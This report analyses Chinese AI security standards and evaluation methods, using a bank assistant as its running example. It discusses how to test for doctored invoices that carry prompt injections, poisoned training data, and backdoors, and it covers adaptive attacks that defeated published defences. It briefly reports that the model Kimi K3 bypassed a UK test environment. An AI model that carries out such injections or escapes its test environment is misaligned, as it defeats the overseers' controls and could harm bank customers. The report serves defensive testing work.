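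The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (2025) has since drafted a standard that follows GB/T 42888 but covers attacks in more detail, with a chapter on methods for testing adversarial attacks. It also has separate assessments for generative algorithms and for those that classify or predict. This suggests that at least some laboratories wanted more guidance than the national standard gave, although associations also write standards to promote their members' work.

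GB/T 45288.2-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), also sets metrics and test methods for large models, so a laboratory could easily choose it for security testing by mistake. Its metrics measure how well a model understands and generates material, and an assistant could score very well on them but still pay a doctored invoice.

### Question banks for generative AI

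The most detailed of the Chinese standards, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), covers generative AI services. Issued on 25 April 2025, it took effect on 1 November. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services. Finance is one of these services, so a wrong interest rate from a bank's AI assistant could count as a failure.

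The provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14, and updates it at least monthly. The provider also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse to answer and one of questions it should answer. The second bank prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

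Assessors then draw questions at random. The table shows how GB/T 45654 handles the seven points for this test.

| Point | What the standard provides |
|---|---|
| Object | The model's direct output, before any other processing |
| Threat model | None: no attacker's goal, knowledge, access or budget |
| Test set | The provider's own question banks |
| Procedure | At least 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software; at least 300 from each refusal bank |
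| Metric | Share of answers free of all 31 risks; share of questions refused |
| Pass mark | At least 90% of answers acceptable; at least 95% of forbidden questions refused; at most 5% of permitted ones refused |
| Retesting | After every important update |

A 90 per cent pass mark allows one unacceptable answer in ten, but customers should see fewer bad answers than the test finds. The mark applies to the model's raw output, and providers also have to screen what users type. The test questions are also meant to provoke bad answers, unlike most customers' questions.

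Two laboratories could still get different results because the standard has no common question bank and doesn't fix how many times to ask the model each question or how random the model's answers should be. A provider that writes easy questions will pass more easily than one that writes hard ones, even if both follow the rules. The standard also doesn't define an "important" update.

The standard requires providers to check their models regularly for backdoors and to monitor inputs for injection, data theft and adversarial attacks. The assessor checks this by looking for a detection plan, logs and records of what the provider did. The standard doesn't require anyone to plant a backdoor to see whether the provider can find it, or to send the assistant a malicious invoice. Good records are useful evidence that a company is trying, but they don't show how often attacks succeed.

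Much of this is because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, which is also why CSET's translator usually rendered *anquan* in it as "safety". CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because competition is intense and Chinese companies replace their models quickly.

### What a 90 per cent pass shows

If 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions produce acceptable answers, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

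1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 percentage points. The true pass rate is then probably between 88.1 and 91.9 per cent. This formula assumes a very large question bank. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the assessors have already seen half of it, and the margin for the whole bank falls to about 1.3 points. The smaller margin applies only to that bank and gives no extra information about questions that the provider never wrote.

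The standard sets no margin of error, so a model with a true pass rate of exactly 90 per cent would pass a single check roughly half the time. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is at least 90 per cent, an assessor could require 917 acceptable answers instead of 900. A model at exactly 90 per cent would reach 917 about one time in 25.

The refusal test is less precise because it uses only 300 questions from each bank. At a refusal rate of 95 per cent, the margin of error is about 2.5 points. A model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass.

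An overall average can also hide a complete failure on one risk. A set of 2,000 questions may include only 20 on the disclosure of trade secrets, or about ten in a sample of 1,000. If the model fails all ten, its overall score falls by one percentage point. For a bank whose assistant reads customers' contracts, this risk could matter more than most of the other 30. A separate pass mark for each risk would help, but it would need far more questions, because ten answers are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

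Checks on training data have a similar weakness. Under GB/T 45654, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. The fraudster in the bank's threat model publishes 500 poisoned documents in a million, so a sample of 4,000 will contain two on average and has an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one. But the inspectors are looking for illegal or harmful content, so an ordinary-looking document with the fraudster's chosen phrase would probably pass. Even if they noticed the poisoned documents, the data could still pass, because the standard allows up to 160 unacceptable items in a sample of that size.

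### From a failure rate to an attacker's chances

A pass rate describes a single attempt, but the supplier with the doctored invoices can make a hundred. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give him a 63 per cent chance of at least one payment. If the chance is 10 per cent, he needs only 22 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance. A failure rate that seems acceptable when the result is an awkward answer could therefore be disastrous when the result is a payment.

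The attempts may not be independent, though. If the supplier sends the same invoice a hundred times and the assistant always treats it the same way, the last 99 attempts don't improve his chance of success. If he learns from each failure, his chance could be much higher than 63 per cent.

The measured success rate also depends on which attacks the laboratory chooses. If it writes 20 invoices in each of 50 styles, and one style works half the time while the others never work, ten of the 1,000 invoices succeed and the laboratory reports 1 per cent. But a supplier who knows the successful style has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two tries. A standard should therefore require laboratories to report the result for each kind of attack and highlight the most successful, because an attacker who knows which kind works best has no reason to use the others.

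### New documents for agents

In January 2026, TC260 released a draft practice guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, on the secure use of AI in all industries. Two of China's largest banks, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China, helped to draft it. The guide covers seven stages of an AI application's life, from planning to retirement. At the planning stage, an organisation gives the application one of five risk grades, then checks that every company involved has a security capability of at least the same level.

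The guide comes closer to MIIT's request than GB/T 45654 does. Before deployment, a system that affects major decisions should undergo tests for interpretability, transparency, robustness to interference with its inputs, and backdoors. But TC260 gives no metric, number of attempts or pass mark for these tests. For machines that move, TC260 does list events that a tester can see, such as an unplanned collision, violent shaking or frequent freezing.

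TC260 recommends repeating the tests every year and whenever monitoring finds a small change in risk. After a serious incident or a marked change in the system's setting, scale or intelligence, it recommends that the organisation test whether its security design still works, and return to the planning stage if it doesn't. Yearly tests alone would be too infrequent for an assistant whose model changes every month. The draft relies on version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which version 3.0 has since replaced, so TC260 would need to update the draft before finalising it.

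Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, reports the publication of GB/Z 185-2026, eight guidance documents on how agents identify themselves and connect to one another. They cover topics such as identity codes, identity management, how agents find and describe one another, and tool calls. More than 30 organisations, led by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, wrote them. Like the unique identities in TC260's framework, the identity codes would not stop the bank's own assistant from obeying an instruction in a contract.

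On 29 July 2026, TC260 opened a two-week consultation on a practice guide for interactions between AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026). MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reports that the draft recommends safeguards for identity authentication, access control and secure communication between agents and between agents and outside tools.

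The standard that could matter most, "basic security requirements for agent applications", is not yet finished. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) names it first in the title of a plan for 29 mandatory standards. Drafting had begun by mid-September, and The Standard quotes Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, as saying it would be the first of its kind in the world.

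A mandatory standard needs clearer tests than a guide does, because a company that fails them can face legal consequences. A rule such as "The agent shall resist prompt injection" would be almost impossible to enforce fairly. Regulators could enforce a limit of "no more than one unauthorised payment in 6,000 attempts with the following kinds of document", but criminals might soon find another kind of document. The drafters could put the duty to test in the mandatory standard and the list of attacks in a guide, which TC260 can update more quickly.

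TC260's January draft takes its definitions of an AI application and an adversarial example from documents by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). It also lists three of their broader standards as references: ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, 5338 on life-cycle processes and 5339 on AI applications. These standards help an organisation assign responsibilities and give companies in different countries a common vocabulary, but following them does not show how well a system resists attack. For example, a bank could follow all three and still not know how many doctored invoices its AI assistant would pay.

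### Measuring what a model gives away

MIIT's paragraph also named privacy, which evaluators can measure in at least two ways. They can check whether the developer was allowed to use personal data, or try to extract personal data from the finished model.

GB/T 45654 mostly takes the first approach. Assessors sample at least 1,000 items, or 10 per cent, of the training data that contain personal information and check that every person consented or that the law allowed the use without consent. They also search at least 4,000 items from the whole training set for personal information that the developer may have missed. The question bank includes at least 20 questions on infringements of privacy and another 20 on personal information, but general questions are unlikely to reveal whether a model has memorised a particular customer's record.

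A laboratory can measure leakage from the model by running a membership inference attack on a list of records that were in the training data and a similar list that weren't. The share of correct guesses is the obvious metric, but it can be very misleading. Suppose an attack can tell with certainty whether one person in ten was in the training data, and guesses at random for everyone else. It will be right 55 per cent of the time, which looks only slightly better than chance, although a tenth of the people have lost their privacy completely.

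A better metric is the number of true members the attack finds at a fixed, low rate of false accusations, such as one in 1,000. Measuring this takes a lot of data. With 10,000 people who weren't in the training set, the laboratory expects only about ten false accusations, with a margin of error of about six.

Laboratories can also test whether a model memorises its training data by planting a secret in that data. Before training, the developer adds an invented record with a random six-digit code, which has a million possible values. After training, the laboratory ranks all the codes by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model has not memorised the planted code, its rank should be random. If the code ranks tenth, an attacker who follows the ranking needs to try only ten codes instead of up to a million, a gain of log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000 / 10), or about 16.6 bits. The laboratory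 knows the right answer in advance, but the test needs the developer's help, and a real customer's record may be easier or harder to memorise than an invented one.

Both tests use known attacks, so a better attack could find more. Differential privacy offers a guarantee instead. The developer limits how much any one record can influence the training and adds random noise. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

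true detections ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × false accusations

where both sides are rates and ε is the privacy budget. If ε is 1 and an attacker accepts false accusations of 1 per cent, he can detect at most 2.7 per cent of the true members, whatever method he uses. If ε is 5, the formula gives 148 per cent, which is no limit at all, and even the stricter form of the bound allows him to detect about 99 per cent. A supplier who advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has therefore said very little. Smaller values usually make the model less accurate, because they require more noise.

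Privacy is the easier of the paragraph's two properties to test, because the laboratory can count detections, measure a rank or, in some cases, prove a limit. But people still have to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

### Why interpretability has no agreed test

Interpretability is harder because people want explanations for different reasons. A customer may want to know how to get a blocked payment approved, an engineer may want to find a backdoor, and a regulator may want to know whether the bank discriminates. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the others.

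There is usually no right answer to compare an explanation with, either. Even the simple fraud filter from the threat models shows the problem. It adds twice the amount and half the lateness of the hour, then subtracts the age of the receiving account. Suppose a blocked transfer has an amount of 0.6, a lateness of 0.4 and an account age of 0.7 on the filter's scale, so its score is 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.7.

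One analyst compares each value with zero and reports that the account's age counted in the customer's favour by 0.7. Another compares the transfer with an average one, whose values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, and reports that the account's age counted against the customer by 0.2, because the account was newer than average. Both calculations are correct, and the analysts agree about how the filter works, but their explanations differ because they chose different starting points. A large language model has billions of weights instead of three, so analysts have many more such choices to make.

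Researchers can test explanations in several ways. They can remove the words that an explanation names as important and see whether the output changes, but the shortened text may be unlike the model's training data, and that alone could change the output. They can ask people to read the explanation and predict the model's next answer, but this partly measures how clever the people are. They can also plant a backdoor in the model and see whether an analyst finds it.

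The planted backdoor is probably the best of these for security, because the right answer is known and the task resembles a defender's work. A laboratory could give ten analysts 20 models, half of them with backdoors, and count the correct findings. But analysts who find simple planted backdoors might still miss one hidden by a skilled attacker.

TC260's January draft lists interpretability among the properties to test, but does not specify which of these purposes it should serve. A useful standard could start with narrower questions, such as whether the bank can find out which document caused the payment. The answer depends on records as much as on the model's inner workings, and two laboratories could agree on it.

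### Testing another country's models

A shared procedure would be especially useful when laboratories in one country test models from another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the US government's main point of contact with industry for testing commercial AI systems. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that CAISI asked the public in January 2026 how to measure and improve the security of agents. In February, NIST (2026) started an initiative on agent standards, which includes work on identity and authorisation. The United States was therefore also still looking for methods when TC260 published its draft guide.

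To compare test results fairly, laboratories need to test the same model. Chinese developers release many models with open weights, so laboratories in Beijing and Washington can already download the same file and check that their copies are identical. They can be much less sure with an online service, whose owner can change the model or its filters without notice. But testing the weights doesn't cover the service that customers use, because the file doesn't include the provider's safeguards.

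Foreign tests can also produce findings that matter to a model's developer. According to The Standard, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. If the institute and a Chinese laboratory used the same weights, tools, instructions and number of runs, they could find out whether the result was repeatable. Otherwise, critics and testers could each attribute conflicting results to the other's set-up.

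A common procedure would be much less useful when the countries disagree about what counts as a failure. The first group of risks in GB/T 45654 includes harm to the national image and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. An answer that counts as a failure in China might be ordinary political discussion in the United States. Two laboratories could ask the same 1,000 questions, record the same answers and report very different pass rates. They could still publish the answers, so that others can see how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the scoring.

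The two governments should find it easier to agree on what counts as a successful attack on an AI agent. Both would treat a payment to a thief as a failure, and an account record shows whether it happened. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by four engineers at China Mobile, proposes an international method for testing agents. It sets out four main dimensions and 55 metrics, and combines static tests, tests of running systems and staged attacks. The engineers submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. It is only a first draft for information, but the task force is a sensible choice because engineers from both countries can comment there.

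### Can a standard test measure resistance?

The third claim in MIIT's implied argument is that standard tests can measure how well a system resists a given attacker. This is true for some attackers. If the attacker has a fixed budget and success leaves a clear record, a laboratory can estimate the attacker's chance of success and state a margin of error. The method is much weaker when people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, and it hardly exists for interpretability. China's standards also use the method less than they could, because the standard with the most precise numbers does not apply them to attacks.

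Even a good test can mislead if companies can repeat it until they pass. TC260's January draft recommends that an organisation whose system narrowly fails should adjust the model and retest it until it passes. This is reasonable engineering, but it inflates the final score. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 89 per cent and the adjustments make no real difference. The model has about a one-in-six chance of scoring at least 90 per cent on a fresh sample of 1,000 questions, but about a 60 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five tries. A standard can reduce this problem by requiring companies to report every attempt and reserving some questions for a final test that they can take only once.

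The remaining obstacle is the time testing takes. Suppose the bank wants a supplier with 100 independent tries to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of stealing a payment. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a laboratory needs about 5,840 attempts without a success. At five minutes each, one tester would need about twelve weeks to test one attacker against one version of the assistant. If the bank changes the model every month, the result will be out of date before the tester has finished.

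## Automated attack-and-defence platforms

Software could cut those twelve weeks of testing to about 40 minutes by attacking 50 copies of the bank's assistant at once, at 20 seconds per attempt. MIIT calls for this kind of software in its draft plan, under the name "automatic attack-and-defence platforms", and Chinese laboratories had built early versions before the draft came out. Whether the results are meaningful depends on which attacks the platform tries and how it decides that an attack has succeeded.

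### Attacks on AI and attacks by AI

Like "AI security", "automatic attack and defence" is ambiguous. It can refer to platforms on which an AI system is the target, or to platforms on which AI attacks and defends an ordinary computer network. MIIT almost certainly wanted the first kind, because the preceding task concerns techniques for attacking and defending AI models.

China's national test of AI in cybersecurity covers AI in both attack and defence. Zerkalo, an Azerbaijani news site, reports that 251 teams from 151 organisations took part in 2026. They looked for software vulnerabilities, detected attacks, analysed security logs and identified suspicious activity by AI agents. *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, confirms that the results came out in Jinan on 14 September, at the same ceremony as version 3.0 of TC260's framework, but it gives no figures, so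 Zerkalo is the only source for the size of the test.

The test probably began with an announcement on 18 May by China's national computer emergency response team. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) describes a testing initiative guided by the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies. 人民網日本語版's *「2025年国家サイバーセキュリティPRウィーク」で重要な成果の数々が発表* (2025) reports results from a test of the same kind a year earlier, so this was not the first round. The test is easy to confuse with a contest in Hong Kong that drew 290 teams. In the contest's final on 23 August 2026, 40 teams sent AI agents they had designed into a simulated network, according to 中国网信杂志's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026).

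A high score is a good result on a platform that tests how well an AI agent can attack software, but a bad one if it counts successful attacks on the AI itself. CyberGym is the first kind of platform and measures what share of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real software an agent can reproduce. IT之家's *国际 AI 安全榜单 CyberGym 今日放榜* (2026) calls it an "AI security" benchmark and reports that a Chinese system, DoGNAVY, came third with 90.8 per cent. CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) gives 91.2 per cent for a system from Fudan University. If 91.2 per cent of attacks on a bank's AI assistant succeeded, the bank would have to withdraw it. The CyberGym score also doesn't show whether DoGNAVY itself would obey a hostile instruction hidden in the code it examines.

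Chinese officials want both to use AI for security and to secure AI itself. In a speech on 14 September, Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration, called for a national network defence with AI at its core and for better protection and security testing of AI, as 中国网's *2026年国家网络安全宣传周网络安全技术高峰论坛在济南举行* (2026) reports. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's 2026 catalogue lists "automated attack and defence" under the use of AI for security, so a company that searched it for MIIT's phrase would find network defence. The American AI Cyber Challenge, which the defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, has an equally ambiguous name. *SoK* (2026), the first systematic study of the challenge, describes it as a contest in automatically finding and repairing flaws in open-source software.

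The two kinds of platform still depend on each other, because an agent that defends a network is itself an AI system. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *人工智能赋能网络空间安全* that attackers can hijack defending agents through poisoned add-ons, prompt injection or a tampered supply chain, often without any obvious sign. Conventional defences monitor the traffic between machines and can't easily follow an agent's reasoning or its use of tools. Because such an agent usually has wide permissions, the damage can spread past the barriers between networks. A bank that buys a defending agent should therefore use the kind of platform that MIIT asked for to attack the agent before deploying it.

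### One round of testing

To test the bank's assistant against doctored invoices, its engineers would connect a copy of the assistant to the platform through an adapter, a small program that converts the platform's requests into the format the assistant expects and returns its answers. The copy would have fictional customers and a payment tool that records transfers without sending money. It should also include the assistant's memory and the bank's payment checks, because testing the language model alone would show which payments it requests but not whether the bank would make them.

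The engineers then load the supplier's threat model as a set of limits on what the platform may do. The platform can move the copy's clock forward, so the supplier's 60 days can pass in minutes. Having software enforce the limits also helps, because a human tester who knows the system may use that knowledge without noticing.

Platforms generate attacks in three main ways. The simplest is to take them from a library of attacks that have worked before. A platform can also vary the stored attacks, for example by changing the language, the layout or the position of the hostile text. The most powerful way is to search, which means trying an attack, measuring how close it came to succeeding and using the result to choose the next one. A platform that has an image classifier's weights can calculate how to change each pixel. When the target is an AI assistant, a second language model usually proposes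 new wording.

During the run, the platform repeats each attack several times and restores the copy to its starting state between attacks that should be independent. It also sends genuine invoices. It can then determine whether an attack caused a payment by reading the transfer record. For other outcomes, such as harmful financial advice, it usually relies on another AI model, known as an automatic judge.

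Suppose 80 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The engineers add a filter that rejects suspicious invoices, and the platform repeats the run. The attack success rate falls from 8 per cent to 1 per cent, but the filter also rejects 30 of 1,000 genuine invoices. At that rate, if customers send a million genuine invoices a month, the bank will reject 30,000 of them.

The final report has to give both rates, the limits on the attacker, and the versions of the assistant, the filter and the attack library, or nobody can repeat the run. It also has to state whether the platform reused the old invoices against the filter or wrote new ones to get past it.

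### What the existing platforms test

The early Chinese tools mostly attacked image recognition. ARES, from Tsinghua University, is a software library for comparing image classifiers under attack. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) ran 15 attacks against 16 defended models. They plotted how each model's accuracy fell as the attacker changed the image more or searched for longer. The curves showed that the ranking of two models could change with the attacker's settings, which a single score for each model would have hidden. Training on adversarial examples was among the most effective defences, and defences that add randomness did relatively well against attackers who can only query the model.

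Baidu's AdvBox, which Goodman and colleagues described in *Advbox* (2020), makes adversarial examples for models built with six common machine-learning frameworks. It can also attack online services whose model weights the user can't see, and it covers some physical attacks, such as a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides the wearer from software that detects people.

RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua, turned this kind of research into a commercial product, RealSafe, which it launched in April 2020. Customers can use RealSafe to test a model without writing code, and it then offers a defence. At the launch, RealAI claimed that RealSafe had made some face-comparison services more than 40 per cent more secure. That could mean the attack success rate fell from 100 per cent to 60, or from 1 per cent to 0.6, and a buyer can't tell which without knowing the threat model and the metric.

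NIST's Dioptra, whose first full version came out in 2024, is more a test bench than a scanner. Users supply their own models, attacks and defences, and the software records each run so that others can repeat it. It suits a laboratory measuring how much a given attack harms a given model better than a bank that doesn't yet know which attacks to worry about.

Language models need different attacks and therefore different tools. garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company Nvidia, closely follows the first half of the cycle, looking for weaknesses but leaving the repairs to the user. Its "generators" connect to the target, its "probes" send attacks and its "detectors" judge the answers (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024).

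AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the bank's problem. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests for agents that use tools. One of its four simulated settings is a bank, where an agent may have to pay a bill described in a file that contains hostile text. AgentDojo checks what happened to the simulated account instead of using another model to judge whether the attack worked. Users can also add defences and compare them.

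The newest Chinese platform is FlagSafe, which is for large language models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released it in May 2026 with Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other partners. According to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026), it has three parts: attacks, defences, and a "white box" part that examines how a model works inside. The white-box part also addresses MIIT's request for work on interpretability. The announcement gives no test results and describes a collection of research projects, so it is unclear how much of the cycle FlagSafe runs automatically.

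### When the automatic judge is wrong

Suppose 5 per cent of attacks truly succeed. The judge recognises 90 per cent of the successes but also flags 10 per cent of the failures by mistake. The platform then reports

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14

or 14 per cent, nearly three times the true rate. Out of 1,000 attacks it flags 140, and only 45 of those are real. The judge looks fairly accurate, but there are 19 failures for every success, so even a small share of wrongly flagged failures outnumbers the successes.

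The error also makes improvements look smaller. If a new defence cuts the true rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the reported rate falls only from 14 per cent to 10.8 per cent. Even a perfect defence would have a reported rate of 10 per cent. For a very weak system, the reported rate is too low. If 80 per cent of attacks truly succeed, the platform reports 74 per cent. With this judge, the two rates agree only at 50 per cent.

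If the bank knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the figure:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarms) / (share of successes caught − false alarms)

In the example this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the right answer. But the result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the judge flags 12 per cent of failed attacks rather than 10, the true success rate is 2.6 per cent, and if it flags 8 per cent, the true rate is 7.3 per cent. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within two percentage points either way would require people to check about 860 failed attacks by hand, which uses up some of the time the platform saved.

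Errors of this kind have misled researchers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that common ways of scoring jailbreaks exaggerated their success, because they counted answers as successes when the model had stopped refusing but said nothing useful to a criminal.

Search makes the problem worse because a platform that keeps high-scoring answers will drift towards those the judge scores too highly. If the judge is a language model, it also reads text written by an attacker, which may directly affect its score. Chen and colleagues consider a model's assessment of itself unreliable and recommend an independent evaluator outside the agent. At the very least, the bank shouldn't use its assistant's own model as the judge, and for payments it doesn't need a judge.

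### Why stored attacks overrate a defence

An attack library contains attacks written before the defence existed. The defence's designers have often seen those attacks, or similar ones, and may have trained the defence on them. Even if the bank's filter stops every stored invoice, the bank learns little about whether it would stop a supplier who writes a different invoice after his first one fails.

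An adaptive attacker takes the defence into account, looking for text that both redirects the assistant and passes the filter, and using each rejection to improve the next attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in this way. Attack success rates were originally reported as close to zero for most of the defences, but attacks fitted to each one raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of them. The researchers used several kinds of automated search and also held a contest with more than 500 people, who between them beat every defence they faced.

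Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had found much the same for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight defences and bypassed all of them, with attack success rates above 50 per cent each time. The pattern had appeared earlier in image classifiers, where *Obfuscated Gradients* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and overcame six completely and one partially.

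The defences did badly in these tests, but a bank shouldn't treat 90 per cent as a supplier's chance of stealing money, because the researchers knew how the defences worked and could make far more attempts than a supplier with 100 documents. Most of the defences also relied on recognising hostile text, through instructions to the model, extra training or filters. Asking the owner to confirm each new account doesn't rely on that, though a careless owner could still approve the payment.

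For MIIT's implied argument, this means that a platform's score carries over to real use only if its attacks involve at least as much effort as the real attacker's. A platform can show this by plotting success against effort, much as the ARES curves do. For example, a platform searching for ways around the bank's filter might get a payment in 1 per cent of searches by the first attempt, 15 per cent by the hundredth and 60 per cent by the thousandth. The bank can then read off 15 per cent for its supplier with a hundred attempts. Replaying only the old invoices would have given a figure of 1 per cent.

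### The case for automation and the case against

Automated platforms are usually promoted for their coverage. From 20 kinds of document, 30 places to hide text, ten languages and five wordings, a platform can generate 30,000 tests, which no team would write by hand. That number overstates the coverage, since every test hides an instruction in a document, and a filter that catches hidden instructions may stop nearly all the tests. They are still worth running, because defences often have mundane gaps, such as a filter that works in Chinese but not in Vietnamese.

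A stronger argument for a platform is that it can rerun every old attack before each update, which is tedious work that people tend to skip. The bank changes its model every month, and a change that makes the assistant more polite can bring back a weakness that the engineers had already fixed. Some of the attacks should stay hidden from the engineers, like the secret invoices in a standard test.

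Faster testing helps less than it seems to when people have to check the results. With the judge from the example, 30,000 tests produce 4,200 alarms, of which 2,850 are false. Sorting all the alarms at two minutes each takes 140 hours. A better judge or a transfer record removes most of this work, so spending on judging probably does more good than spending on generating more attacks.

Critics object, largely correctly, that a platform finds only what its builders designed it to detect. A platform built in 2021 from the early Chinese lists would have missed prompt injection, which the lists omitted. Search widens the range of attacks, but someone still has to define what counts as a successful attack, and a platform that checks only for transfers won't detect the assistant reading out another customer's balance. The best reply is to have people look for new kinds of attack and then use the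 platform to check every later version for each one. The contest with 500 participants suggests that people are still worth paying for this.

The other objection is that attackers can use a platform too. A criminal could run the same software to find the most effective invoice against the bank's assistant. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has written that AI greatly lowers the skill and cost needed to attack networks, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. An automated platform could do the same for attacks on AI.

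Defenders reply that the tools help them more than they help attackers. The bank can attack its own copy without limit, with full access to the weights, and fix the weaknesses it finds, while a criminal has to query the live service, where the bank can notice and block him. This argument is persuasive for a closed model, but if the assistant runs on an open-weight model, the criminal can download the same weights and run the same platform unobserved. A vendor can ask customers to prove that they own the system they want to test, but nobody can recall an open-source tool already in circulation. A bank that builds on an open model should therefore assume that criminals have already run the same tests.

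## AI security ranges: testing whole systems in a replica environment

An AI security range reproduces a bank's AI assistant along with the people and systems around it, so testers can see how far an attack spreads and how long the bank takes to stop it. An automated platform's test ends once it has recorded a payment to the wrong account. A range also covers what happens next, when a customer complains, an analyst looks through the transfers, and somebody decides whether to switch the assistant off.

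### What a range adds

The *Glossary* of CYBER RANGES, a company in the cyber range business, quotes the European Cyber Security Organisation's definition of a range as a platform for interactive simulations of an organisation's computers, industrial equipment and applications, including attacks, users' activities and outside services. *Downrange* (Cary, 2022), a survey of Chinese ranges for CSET, reports that most ranges consist of virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Virtual machines are cheap, so a range can grow quickly. An AI security range also contains the AI system, with its memory, tools and permissions.

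A benchmark is much simpler, because it is a fixed set of questions with known answers. For the bank's assistant, the three kinds of test compare like this:

| Test | What the bank learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: 1,000 fixed invoices to label as safe or suspicious | How often the model recognises a doctored invoice | Whether the assistant would pay one |
| Platform: automated attacks on a copy of the assistant | How often an attack leads to a payment, and after how much effort | Whether anyone would notice, and what they would do |
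| Range: a replica with customers, staff, alerts and other bank systems | How long a theft goes on, how many customers it affects and how well the bank recovers | How often rare failures occur, because each exercise takes hours or days |

Suppose the testers use the contract that plants a false account number in the assistant's memory. Tests on a platform show that the attack works in 8 per cent of trials. On a range, 500 simulated shop owners upload the contract and 40 of them lose money. The monitoring software sends an alert within minutes, but to a mailbox nobody reads at weekends. On Monday the fraud team switches the assistant off, reinstalls the model and restores everything else from a backup. The thefts resume because the backup contains the false account number.

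How quickly a bank responds to an attack can matter more than how often the attack succeeds. If an attack causes 20 wrong payments an hour, each of 3,000 yuan, and the bank takes eight hours to notice and stop it, the bank loses 20 × 3,000 × 8 = 480,000 yuan. A filter that halves the number of wrong payments would save 240,000 yuan, while cutting the response time to one hour would save 420,000. An attack-and-defence platform can help estimate the number of wrong payments an hour but not the response time, so a bank that uses only a platform may spend its money on the filter instead of a faster response.

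A range can also test how much protection a permission rule gives. Suppose the owner has to confirm every new account. On a platform, a script normally stands in for the owner, so the rule appears to stop every theft if the script always refuses and none if it always agrees. On a range, volunteers can play the owners. If they approve 20 of 80 false payments, the rule stops three-quarters of the thefts. The real figure may well be lower, since volunteers in a security exercise are probably more careful than a busy shop owner.

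The main statistical weakness of a range is that it produces few trials. If the bank runs ten independent exercises and its staff catch the thief every time, the bank can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that they would miss him less than about 26 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to measure the success rate on a platform and the response time on a range.

### China's cyber ranges

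The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up what appears to be China's first national cyber range in 2010, two years after DARPA began a similar project in the United States. Cary could not find out where the Chinese range was, which universities took part or what came of it. By September 2022, 19 of China's 34 provinces had built ranges or were building them.

Ranges were therefore already common when MIIT drafted its plan. In the draft, published in its *Open Solicitation of Opinions on the Three-Year Action Plan* (2021), MIIT also calls for a "security twin testbed" that combines a virtual environment with real equipment. Real equipment is useful because a real power-station controller can fail in ways that the programmer of a simulated one did not anticipate. Cary notes that ranges for industrial control systems often include the actual hardware for this reason.

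Some Chinese cities have also built ranges that simulate their own networks of cameras, vehicles and public services. In a "digital twin" range, engineers copy the structure of the city's actual network instead of using a generic model. Chengdu's range hosted a 32-hour contest in 2021 in which more than 30 teams competed for control of simulated electricity, transport and water systems. Cary was unsure whether the simulation was detailed enough to count as a digital twin.

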